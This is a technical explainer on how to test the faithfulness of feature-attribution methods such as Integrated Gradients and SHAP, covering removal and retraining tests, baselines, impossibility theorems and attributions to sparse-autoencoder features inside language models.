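comprehensiveness = F(x) − F(x without R)

sufficiency = F(x) − F(only R)

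where F is the probability of the predicted answer. High comprehensiveness means that the model needed the selected words. Low sufficiency means that those words were enough by themselves, so despite the name, a lower number is better.

The length of R confounds comparisons between methods, because selecting the whole text gives a perfect sufficiency of 0. A fair comparison therefore uses the same number of words for each method. *ERASER* also includes words that human annotators marked as supporting the answer. Agreement with those annotations shows that an explanation seems reasonable to people, but the model may have used different words.

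If we select two features in the three-feature function, x₁ and x₂ give a comprehensiveness of 6 and a sufficiency of 1, while x₁ and x₃ give 7 and 6. The second set is therefore better on comprehensiveness, where higher is better, but worse on sufficiency, where lower is better. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that such reversals are possible between any two of infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Averaging the measures would hide the conflict without settling which kind of faithfulness matters.

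### When removal creates an unnatural input

All of these tests run the model on inputs that may be unlike its training data. If half the pixels in a photograph are painted grey, the model's score might fall because the picture looks strange, even if those pixels were unimportant.

The effect can be large. When Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, removed a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to classify them remained.

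Cui and Fan (2026), in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, object that removal also breaks the relationships between inputs. For instance, replacing a loan applicant's high income with an average one while leaving the tax paid unchanged describes a person who is unlikely to exist. They also object to judging credit by removal at all. They argue that a couple's child would not exist without the father, so a removal test would give him all the credit. This is again a product of two features. The test correctly finds that the outcome depends entirely on each parent, but it is a mistake to read that effect as a share of the credit.

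The replacement value also affects the result. Suppose someone computes attributions for the product with a baseline of (0, 0) but tests them by replacing removed features with 1. Removing x₁ lowers the score from 6 to 3, so its attribution of 3 appears correct. Removing x₂ lowers the score by 4, although its attribution is also 3. The match for x₁ is a coincidence, because the test and the attribution use different values for a removed feature.

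For images, Petsiuk and colleagues use a constant colour in the deletion test because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. They use a blurred background in the insertion test because an oval patch on a plain background can look like a balloon. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues, with theory and examples, that the ranking of attribution methods is highly sensitive to the choice of replacement. A method's lead is more convincing if it holds across several kinds of replacement.

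There are three main remedies:

- Use more natural replacements, for example by having another model paint in the missing region or by averaging over plausible values. Ancona and colleagues describe averaging over image patches as extremely slow and only marginally better than a fixed baseline. A painted-in region can also bring back the information the test meant to remove.
- Train the model on incomplete inputs from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this part of its definition of faithfulness. The attributions must predict the effects of a chosen family of changes within a set tolerance, and the model's training must have covered inputs changed in that way. This is the cleanest solution for a new model, but applying it to a model already in use would mean replacing that model.
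- Retrain a separate model after removing the features, and measure how much accuracy it loses.

### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues call the last approach ROAR, for RemOve And Retrain. For every image in the training and test sets, it ranks the pixels and replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour. It then trains networks from scratch on the altered images and measures their accuracy. If the ranking identifies the informative pixels, accuracy should fall sharply, or at least further than it does after removing random pixels.

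"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three image datasets. The test removes the highest-ranked pixels, retrains the network on the altered images and measures how much accuracy falls. It used five networks for each altered dataset, about 2,700 in all. Removing the pixels ranked highest by Integrated Gradients reduced accuracy less than removing random pixels, on every dataset and at every level of removal. The same was true of plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network. All three methods had appeared to work when the networks were not retrained.

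Two details of the experiment may have contributed to the poor result for Integrated Gradients. The experiment ranked pixels by signed attribution, so those with large negative values came last. Squaring the attributions before ranking, which orders pixels by magnitude, made the method slightly better than random. The experiment also used only 25 steps, far too few for the ImageNet classifier that Swain and Singhi tested.

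ROAR tests a retrained model rather than the one that produced the attributions. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR therefore mainly measures whether a method finds the dataset's key features. If two features carry the same information, the original model may rely entirely on one, but a retrained model can switch to the other, so accuracy may not fall until both are removed.

Hooker and colleagues support ROAR with an artificial example that also illustrates this limitation. They generated data with 16 features, of which only 4 depended on the label, and ranked the 12 uninformative features first. Accuracy fell quickly when they removed these features without retraining the model, but with retraining it didn't fall until all 12 were gone. They conclude that only ROAR showed the ranking was bad.

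In the formula for the data, all 16 features share a noise term, so a linear model can use the 12 uninformative features to estimate the noise and subtract it from the other four. Removing those 12 would then harm the original model because it uses them. The ranking may therefore still describe that model well, even though it is a bad description of which features are related to the label.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023; workshop version 2026) reports that ROAR also has a persistent bias towards blurry attribution maps, as does a related test called ROAD. An experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) fits this finding. The paper's own method scored slightly worse than two methods with smoother maps, and smoothing its maps brought it level with them. A likely reason for the bias is that a retrained network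 can recover the picture from neighbouring pixels when the removed pixels are scattered, but not when they form a solid patch.

### Randomising the model

If attributions describe what a model has learned, they should change when the model loses it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replace a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input. After each step, they recompute the attributions for the same image and compare them with the originals. In a second test, they train a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compare its attributions with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

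A good result in either test is low similarity. Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly changed as Adebayo and colleagues randomised the model's weights, which makes the method unsuitable for finding faults in a model. The result for Integrated Gradients depended on whether they counted the signs of the attributions. The rank correlation between signed attributions fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. When they ignored the signs, the maps remained similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers.

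Yeh and colleagues found the same difference after randomising only the last layer of a ResNet-50. The correlation for Integrated Gradients was 0.18 with signed attributions and 0.61 with their absolute values.

The input itself explains part of this similarity. With a black baseline, a black pixel already equals its baseline value, so its attribution is zero for any network, trained or random, and the map still shows the shape of a white digit on a black background. Looking only at absolute values can also hide a complete reversal. If the product's score changes from x₁·x₂ to −x₁·x₂, the attributions change from 3 and 3 to −3 and −3, but a map of absolute values stays the same.

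The test's result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built images containing two objects and trained one model to recognise the first and another to recognise the second. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object each model used and gave a visibly different map for a random network. Both it and plain gradients passed this version of the test, although Guided Backpropagation had failed the original. When an image contains only one prominent object, the maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight it, so similar maps don't prove that the method ignores the model.

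Passing the test is also weak evidence. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the SHAP version of DeepLIFT was sensitive to random weights and that the rank correlation for Integrated Gradients dropped to nearly zero after the first layer. It suggests that random weights make the network less smooth and its gradients noisier, which alone could change a map. Gradient times input also changes when the weights do, even though it fails the sum rule on the product. The test is useful for rejecting methods, but it can't confirm that a set of attributions is right.

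### Which tests depend on magnitudes

Some of these tests use the attributions' numerical values, and others use only their order. One way to tell them apart is to double every attribution and see whether the result can change.

| Test | What it uses | Can doubling change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity-n as an equation | Values | Yes |
| Infidelity | Values | Yes |
| Sensitivity-n as a correlation | Relative differences between group totals | No |
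| Deletion and insertion | Order | No |
| ROAR | Order | No |
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | Which features are in the top k | No |
| Model randomisation with rank correlation | Order before and after | No |

If an insurer tells a customer that her claims history added $300 to her premium, a good deletion curve doesn't support that figure. The curve would be the same if every attribution were doubled, making this one $600. The insurer needs a test of the attributions' values, such as infidelity, using input changes that match its claim. Infidelity is in squared units of the model's score, so its size is meaningful only relative to that score.

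### How Integrated Gradients and SHAP compare

Tests give conflicting results on whether SHAP is more faithful than Integrated Gradients. Yeh and colleagues measured infidelity by removing square patches from images of handwritten digits (MNIST), from small photographs (CIFAR-10) and from larger ones (ImageNet).

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.25 |
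| Integrated Gradients | 1.88 | 16.03 | 0.24 |
| KernelSHAP | 1.20 | 5.78 | not reported |
| Attributions optimised for this test | 0.46 | 2.27 | 0.04 |

On CIFAR-10, KernelSHAP did much better than Integrated Gradients, which did no better than a single gradient. KernelSHAP may have done better because it fits its attributions to the effects of removing groups of features, which is close to what the test measures. The optimised attributions necessarily came first on all three datasets.

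ROAR shows no such advantage for SHAP on the same kind of images. In the 2021 experiment on smoothing, a retrained network kept its original accuracy on CIFAR-10 until about 70% of the pixels were removed, whether they were ranked by Integrated Gradients or by DeepSHAP, the method behind DeepExplainer. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also used ROAR on CIFAR-10 and found that Integrated Gradients did poorly at finding important pixels, even though it satisfies completeness. DeepSHAP and KernelSHAP are different approximations, so the difference from the infidelity results could come from the estimator as well as the test.

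A more recent comparison found the two methods almost identical, and neither did well. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested whether attributions predict the effect of directly changing features inside a language model. The test changed each of 116 features at the last token of the text. These features were found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal activity into separate components.

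For a neural network, the correlation between attributions and the size of a change's effect on the score was 0.279 for SHAP and 0.278 for Integrated Gradients, which accounts for only about 8% of the variation. Neither method significantly predicted whether a change would raise or lower the score. For a linear model, both methods had correlations of 0.256 for size and −0.054 for direction.

The linear model's own weights did predict direction, with a correlation of 0.410. The attributions may have differed because each one multiplies a feature's weight by its distance from the baseline, so a feature below its baseline gets a negative attribution even if increasing it would raise the score. Changing the features at every token instead of only the last one gave weaker correlations, and those for the neural network were no longer significant.

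Other attribution methods often disagree too. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

Shanklin and colleagues therefore argue that the choice of test needs its own justification. They break each test into three choices: which inputs to compare, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. They suggest justifying these choices by the purpose of the explanation. Their main example is the notice in which US lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. One bank has proposed choosing a fixed number of reasons by their average Shapley contribution. Shanklin and colleagues find that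 the legal setting supports some parts of this procedure but leaves others open.

Such a notice lists reasons without numbers, so the bank mainly needs to know that it chose the right set. Comprehensiveness would be a natural test. The bank would apply it to its own model, replacing each listed feature with a value that a successful applicant might have. ROAR would be a poor choice because it retrains the model, and the retrained model would not be the one that rejected the applicant.

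## Can a complete and converged attribution still mislead?

Suppose a workshop with x₁ bicycle frames and x₂ pairs of wheels can build min(x₁, x₂) bicycles, so one frame and three pairs of wheels make one bicycle. With an empty workshop as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the frame 1 and the wheels 0, while Shapley values give each ½. Both attributions are exact and complete. Sundararajan and colleagues use this function to compare the two methods.

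On the straight line from the baseline to the input, the workshop has α frames and 3α pairs of wheels. Frames are always scarcer, so only frames raise the score, and Integrated Gradients gives them all the credit. Shapley values are instead computed by adding the whole stock of one part at a time. The part added second completes the bicycle and gets the credit. Each part is second in one of the two orderings, so they share the credit equally.

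Integrated Gradients happens to be the better guide here to what the workshop should buy next, because a second frame would allow a second bicycle but a fourth pair of wheels would add nothing. Shapley values are better for showing which parts the bicycle needed, since an attribution of 0 for wheels suggests that the workshop could do without them. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

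### The baseline and the path

The exact attributions also depend on the baseline. The table shows them for the input (1, 3) with three different baselines, each with a score of 0.

| Baseline | Integrated Gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| (0, 2) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| (2, 0) | −½ and 1½ | −½ and 1½ |

With the last baseline, the workshop starts with two frames and no wheels. It gains wheels but loses a frame, so the frames get a negative attribution. The attributions total 1 in every row, and a reader can't tell from them alone which baseline was used.

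Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions can be read as shares of the score. All three baselines meet this condition, so it doesn't determine which one to use. The choice of baseline can have just as large an effect in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which switching from an all-zeros baseline to an average one could reverse the sign of most features' attributions. They don't consider this a failure unless the researcher hides the baseline or presents the result as the only correct one, because changing the baseline changes the question being answered.

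*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) proves that no method can, for every model, divide up F(x) itself without a baseline and also give zero to features that never affect the score. The proof needs only a model that ignores its input and always returns the same number, say 5. No feature affects the score, so every attribution has to be zero, but the attributions also have to add up to 5. Subtracting a baseline score removes the contradiction, because the attributions then have to add up to 5 − 5 = 0.

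Even with the baseline fixed, the attributions depend on the path. Going from (0, 0) to (1, 3), a path that adds all the wheels first gives the frames 1 and the wheels 0, while a path that adds the whole frame first gives the frames 0 and the wheels 1. Other paths give every split in between. For example, if a path adds 0.3 pairs of wheels, then the whole frame, then the remaining wheels, the frame gets credit for 0.3 of the bicycle and the wheels for 0.7.

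### When the path leaves the data

A straight line from a baseline to a real input can pass through inputs unlike anything the model saw in training. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in language models, which represent each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Its baseline set every embedding to zero, so points near the start of the line had embeddings close to zero and corresponded to no text.

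In one example, LLaMA-3.2 predicted that a person described in a text was "liberal". The gradient at the actual input pointed to the word "Columbia" as the main influence, but Integrated Gradients gave far more weight to the first few tokens. Liu and colleagues plotted the gradients along the line from the zero baseline to the input and found that those near the baseline were very large and concentrated on the earliest tokens. They blame the attention sink, which is language models' tendency to direct much of their attention to the start of a text whatever it contains. Halfway along the line, words such as "and" often had the largest gradients.

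These large gradients are part of the integral, so computing it more accurately would not remove them. Liu and colleagues used only 20 steps, which may have added integration error, but extra steps would also sample the region near the baseline. Liu and colleagues ranked tokens by the norm of each token's attribution vector, which ignores signs, so a token can rank high even if its positive and negative attributions nearly cancel.

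They then removed the highest-ranked tokens from 1,000 passages and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell, for six models and two datasets. The table gives three of the twelve results. Larger values are better. Fisher Scope, one of the paper's own methods, uses the gradient at the actual input.

| Model and task | Integrated Gradients | Gradient times input | Fisher Scope |
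|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, final word of a story | 0.69 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, final word of a story | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.41 |
| Gemma-3 4B, translation | 1.34 | 1.17 | 1.20 |

Integrated Gradients did badly on LLaMA but had the best result for Gemma's translations. That lead disappeared when the researchers replaced the removed tokens with a padding token instead of zeros. An all-zeros baseline is therefore risky for language models, though the harm varies by model.

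### What an absent feature means

SHAP involves a similar choice between two versions of v(S). The marginal (or interventional) version takes values for the absent features from the background data regardless of the present features, while the conditional version uses values that are plausible given the present features.

The two can disagree even about whether a feature matters. Suppose x₁ is 1 for people with a high income and 0 for everyone else, and x₂ is 1 for people with a high tax bill. Half the population has both and half has neither. The table shows the exact Shapley values for someone with both, under two models.

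| Model | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | ½ and 0 | ¼ and ¼ |
| 11x₁ − 10x₂ | 5½ and −5 | ¼ and ¼ |

The model in the first row ignores the tax bill. The marginal version gives the bill zero credit, but the conditional version gives it half, because a high tax bill indicates a high income. An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a column should therefore prefer the marginal version.

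The second model makes the same prediction as the first for everyone in the population, since x₁ and x₂ are always equal. Its marginal attributions are much larger because they also depend on the model's scores for a combination that never occurs in the population, a high income with no tax bill. Sarpong and Commey cite a theorem by Janzing and colleagues showing that the two versions can differ by an arbitrary factor when features are perfectly correlated.

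A dishonest developer can exploit this. Slack and colleagues, whose work Sarpong and Commey also describe, trained models that discriminated on real data but not on the unnatural inputs that KernelSHAP creates, so the resulting explanations did not reveal the discrimination. The conditional version avoids such inputs, but it needs a second model to estimate which values are plausible, and errors in that model affect the attributions.

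For tree models, Sarpong and Commey recommend using the marginal version by default and also discussing the conditional version when features are linked by their meaning, such as when one column is calculated from another.

### An impossibility theorem

People often want to know what would happen if a feature changed. An applicant might ask whether a higher income would improve her chances, and a hospital might ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attributions from a large class of methods can be no better than guessing at answering such questions.

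The theorem applies to every method that is both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

The problem can occur even in a model with one feature. Suppose the baseline is 0, the input is 1, and three models each connect the following scores with straight lines.

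| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 0.5 | Score at 1 | Score at 1.2 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With only one feature, completeness forces the attribution to be 1 in every case. But increasing the feature from 1 raises the score in model A, lowers it in model B and leaves it unchanged in model C, so the applicant can't tell from the attribution which model she faces.

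The general proof works the same way. For any chosen behaviour near the input, such as rising or falling, and any chosen attribution, it constructs a model that depends on only one feature and behaves as chosen near the input. Completeness and linearity require that feature's attribution to equal the model's score at the input minus its average score over the baseline inputs. Changing the model's scores elsewhere changes that average, so the attribution can be set to the chosen value without affecting the behaviour near the input.

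Suppose someone uses attributions to decide whether a model's score is rising or falling. She has some chance of being right about the rising model that is hardest for her, and some chance of being right about the hardest falling model. By the theorem, these two chances add up to at most 1, and she would get a total of 1 by tossing a coin.

Two conditions have to hold. Some of the baseline inputs must lie outside the range of values in question, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to allow any chosen behaviour near the input, continued outside that range by functions with two linear pieces. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second condition. Linear models don't, and for them an attribution divided by the distance from the baseline gives the correct slope.

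The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often attributions mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also study simple models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They conclude that at x = 1 the attribution has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the models. For n = 2 and background data split equally between −0.8 and 0.8, the share is about 31%. With 0.8 as the only baseline, it is about 2%, although this baseline also meets their stated condition. The quarter-to-half range therefore seems to need a further assumption, and a suitable baseline can make the sign much more reliable.

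They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. For each feature they tested, they made 20 copies of the input, varied the feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and recorded how the score responded. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing, both at predicting whether an increase would raise the score and at finding features the score was sensitive to. Plain gradients and other local methods could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

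Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on inputs that answer it. The applicant could ask for her score at several higher incomes. Twenty predictions take little time and answer her question directly, but only for the incomes tried and with everything else unchanged. This becomes slow with thousands of features or when combinations of features matter, so attributions may still help in choosing what to test.

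In the example with models A, B and C, all complete methods agree and none of them answers the question. Sarpong and Commey therefore misread the theorem when they take it to mean that disagreement between attribution methods is unavoidable. The theorem also doesn't prove that the attributions are wrong as shares of the change from the baseline. The mistake is to infer from a positive attribution that increasing the feature would raise the score, or from a zero attribution that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues give a real example in which researchers used near-zero Shapley values to conclude that some eligibility criteria for clinical trials had no effect on patients' survival.

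### Relevant features with a Shapley value of zero

Huang and Marques-Silva object to SHAP on logical grounds. They count a feature as relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. By this standard, an irrelevant feature can have a larger Shapley value than a relevant one.

A small model of delivery fees has the same problem. Members always pay $1. Non-members pay $4 for a small order and nothing for a large one. All four combinations of membership and order size are equally common. If a member places a large order, her membership alone guarantees the $1 fee. The size of her order doesn't determine the fee by itself and adds no information once her membership is known, so it is irrelevant to her fee.

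| Features known | Expected fee |
|---|---|
| None | $1.50 |
| Membership | $1.00 |
| Large order | $0.50 |
| Both | $1.00 |

The expected fee falls by $0.50 if we learn about the membership first and rises by $0.50 if we learn about it second. These effects cancel, so membership gets a Shapley value of 0. Order size gets −$0.50, the average of −$1 and 0. These values are exact and add up to the difference between her fee and the average fee. The two features are independent, so the marginal and conditional versions give the same result.

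One reply is to keep Shapley's formula but change the value function. The new v(S) is 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. Membership then gets 1 and order size gets 0. An irrelevant feature always gets 0, because adding it to a set never creates a guarantee. However, the attributions now divide up a guarantee instead of a fee, so they no longer explain why the customer pays $0.50 less than average. The rule also ignores how common each input is, so a set of features that determines the prediction in all but one very rare case has a value of 0.

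Another reply is to dispute the criterion. SHAP measures how information about each feature changes the expected fee, and someone who knows only that the order is large should expect a lower fee. On this view, the −$0.50 correctly measures a change in expectation. That defence is reasonable, but it doesn't help a customer who reads the explanation as advice. She might think her large order saved her money, when a small one would have cost her the same.

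### Do the axioms single out one method?

If a convincing set of requirements left only one method standing, there would be a principled way to choose between 1 and 0 and ½ and ½ for the bicycle. Sundararajan and colleagues offered an argument of this kind for Integrated Gradients. It starts from four axioms:

- The attributions satisfy completeness.
- A feature that the model ignores gets zero.
- Two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions.
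- The attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their attributions.

They used a theorem from the economics of cost sharing to claim that only path methods satisfy all four axioms. They then argued that the straight line is the only single path that gives equal credit to features with identical roles and values. They acknowledged that averages over several paths, including Shapley values, also satisfy the axioms.

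Both steps have gaps. For the bicycle, adding the wheels first gives the frame an attribution of 1 and the wheels 0, and adding the frame first gives the frame 0 and the wheels 1. Doubling the first pair of attributions and subtracting the second gives the frame 2 and the wheels −1, even though adding wheels never reduces the number of bicycles. The method that always combines the two orderings in this way satisfies all four axioms, but it isn't a path method or an average of path methods.

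Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that the economists' theorem covers a different class of functions from those neural networks compute. They restore the uniqueness claims by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It forbids negative attributions when the score never falls as the features move from the baseline to the input, so it rules out attributions of 2 and −1.

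The other step has a gap because the symmetry axiom applies only if the two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, so it doesn't apply at (1, 3). A method could follow the straight line when the values match, add the wheels first when they don't, and still satisfy the axiom. Requiring that attributions not depend on the units of measurement closes this gap. If the workshop counts its wheels in crates of three pairs, the input becomes (1, 1), where a path method must follow the straight line to satisfy symmetry.

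Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's 2025 paper on Integrated Gradients offers four repaired characterisations. Each is a set of axioms that only Integrated Gradients satisfies within a stated class of methods. Proportionality is an axiom that separates Integrated Gradients from Shapley values. It requires attributions to be proportional to the features' values when the score depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. In the earlier example of (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), the Integrated Gradients attributions are in a ratio of exactly 5 to 1, but the Shapley values are not.

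These results help check which properties a method has, but none of them determines which baseline to use. Someone who doesn't care about proportionality also has no reason to reject Shapley values. Taimeskhanov and Garreau question the axioms. They show that completeness and zero credit for unused features already determine every attribution for a model that uses a single feature. Bilodeau and colleagues' proof relies on the same fact. Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider this too restrictive and keep only linearity.

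One version of their alternative, for two features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, gives each feature the average score over all possible values of the other. For x₁·x₂ at (1, 0.5), the attributions are 0.5 and 0.25, which add up to 0.75, although the score is 0.5. Dropping completeness allows more freedom in designing a method, but an attribution of 0.5 is then no longer a share of any known total.

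### What to report

Because exact attributions depend on many choices, Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use these attributions. They do not present it as an agreed standard.

| Item | What the study should state |
|---|---|
| 1 | The model, the input and the score, such as a logit or a probability |
| 2 | What counts as a feature, and any rescaling, smoothing or removal of signs before display |
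| 3 | The baseline or background data |
| 4 | The value function, or how the method alters inputs |
| 5 | The path and number of steps, or the sampling method and number of samples |
| 6 | Which axioms the method satisfies and which it doesn't |
| 7 | The approximation error, random seeds and measures of uncertainty |
| 8 | The result of a test that randomises the model or its training labels |
| 9 | One measure of faithfulness and one of stability |
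| 10 | Known problems that could affect this case, such as correlated features |

The third to fifth items are enough to explain why two correct calculations give different results for the bicycle. The fourth also explains why a column that the model ignores can receive half the credit in the example of people with high incomes and tax bills.

The checklist has no explicit item on what decision the attributions are meant to support. Researchers could complete all ten items and still use SHAP values to advise applicants on how to raise their scores, the use Bilodeau and colleagues warn against. A sensible addition would be an item stating the intended question and the reason for thinking that attributions can answer it.

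One of Sarpong and Commey's examples also shows that a completed item can hide an error. It applies TreeSHAP to a credit model, using 1,000 reference rows, and reports no sampling error under the seventh item. That is true of the calculation for those 1,000 rows, but if they are a random sample of the training data, the study should also report the background error.

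## Do the checks work for features inside a model?

Attributions to inputs can show that a word or pixel mattered, but not how the model used it. Researchers therefore also divide scores among parts inside the network. The smallest part is a neuron, which outputs a single number called its activation. A layer is a group of neurons computed together. IG-Lens, for example, divides a probability among layers. The parts can also be concepts, such as "striped" in Visual-TCAV.

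Single neurons are hard to interpret because the same one often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations in more readable terms. Its encoder turns them into a long list of numbers, nearly all zero, and its decoder tries to turn the list back into the original activations. Each entry in the list measures one learned feature. For activations z,

z = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε,

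where fᵢ is the strength of learned feature i, vᵢ is the pattern it adds to the activations, b is a constant and ε is the leftover that the decoder failed to recover. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained such autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a small language model, and found that the leftover held 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations.

This leftover is a new source of error. The learned features determine the score of a slightly different model, which runs on the reconstructed activations. Attributions can sum exactly to that model's score rather than the original model's.

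### Additivity error and attribution error

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, give each possible mismatch its own name. In their definitions, the total is the sum of the attributions plus the reconstructed model's score when every learned feature is set to zero.

- Fidelity error is the difference between the original model's score and the reconstructed model's score.
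- Additivity error is the difference between the total and the reconstructed model's score.
- Attribution error is the difference between the total and the original model's score.

They measure each as a root-mean-square difference over many inputs. The attribution error can't exceed the sum of the other two.

Suppose the 2 and 3 of the running example are the activations of two neurons, and the rest of the network multiplies them to get a score of 6. An autoencoder with one learned feature per neuron reconstructs the activations as 2 and 2.5, so the reconstructed model's score is 5 and the fidelity error is 1. The table compares three ways of computing the attributions. Insertion switches on one feature while the other stays at zero.

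| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum | Additivity error | Attribution error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Insertion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

The Integrated Gradients attributions pass a sum check against the reconstructed model but miss the original score by 1. More integration steps wouldn't close that gap, because it comes from the reconstruction. Gradient times input overshoots the reconstructed model's score, which partly offsets what the reconstruction lost, so its attribution error is smaller than its additivity error.

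The leftover in this example holds about 2% of the squared length of the activations, but removing it lowers the score by 17%. The variance an autoencoder recovers is therefore a poor guide to how much of the score it recovers.

Gradient times input, insertion and occlusion all give the same attributions when the decoder and the rest of the network are both linear apart from constants. The additivity error is then always zero, so the sum check against the reconstructed model can't fail, and the attribution error equals the fidelity error. This case is common because most methods for discovering concepts use a linear decoder, and many image classifiers compute their logits from the last layer's activations with a linear step.

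Kůr and colleagues confirmed this on ResNet-50 with 25,000 ImageNet photographs for each of three random seeds. They used half the photographs to fit the autoencoders and half to measure the errors. Four kinds of autoencoder with linear decoders had additivity errors below 0.00002. With a nonlinear decoder on the last layer's activations, occlusion's additivity error grew from 0.87 with 5 concepts to 4.46 with 50, while the error for gradient times input fell from 0.25 to 0.09. Gradient times input probably did well because the decoder used ReLUs, and the method's attributions add up exactly in a ReLU network without bias terms.

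Errors also cancelled in these tests. One layer group earlier, with 50 concepts, the additivity error was 4.20 for occlusion and 0.06 for gradient times input, but occlusion's attribution error was about 30% lower. Someone who compared only the totals with the original score would have preferred gradient times input, even though it described the reconstructed model less accurately.

The paper also proves upper limits on these errors. The limit on fidelity error is the reconstruction error multiplied by the most the rest of the network can amplify any change. The measured fidelity error was about a quarter of this limit at the last layer and a tenth at the earlier one, because most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that hardly affected the scores. For the nonlinear decoder, the limit on attribution error was roughly 250 to 700 times the measured error. Running the model once on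 the reconstructed activations to see how far the score moves is much more informative than these limits.

### Keeping the leftover as a node

Giving the leftover its own share of the credit makes the sum match the original score. In the example, the leftover is 0.5 on the second neuron. Integrated Gradients gives 3 to the first feature, 2.5 to the second and 0.5 to the leftover, which add up to 6. The size of the leftover's share matters more than whether the sum matches, because an autoencoder that had learned nothing would also pass this check, with all 6 going to the leftover.

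Marks and colleagues use this approach to find circuits, small sets of internal parts that together produce a behaviour. Their nodes are the learned features at each layer and token, plus error nodes for whatever the features leave out. A node's effect is how much the score would change if the node took the value it has for a different input. For example, the inputs might be "The teacher" and "The teachers", with the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is" as the score. Testing every node separately would take too long, so they estimate the effects from gradients. A single gradient worked well except in the earliest parts of the network, where it underestimated the effects, so they used Integrated Gradients with ten steps.

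The sum of these effects over the whole circuit shouldn't equal the change in score, because the same information passes through several layers and counts again in each. A sum check makes sense only for a set of nodes that carries all the information once, such as every feature and error node at a single point between two layers.

Marks and colleagues tested each circuit by setting every node outside it to its average value and measuring how much of the model's performance remained. On four kinds of subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. But removing the error nodes from the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, severely damaged performance, so much of the behaviour depended on parts that nobody could interpret. The circuit they describe in most detail has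 86 nodes and recovers only 21% of the performance.

### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trace how learned features affect one another in Anthropic's language models. Each layer of these models has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. The researchers train a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP's output from its input. In their cross-layer version, a feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones.

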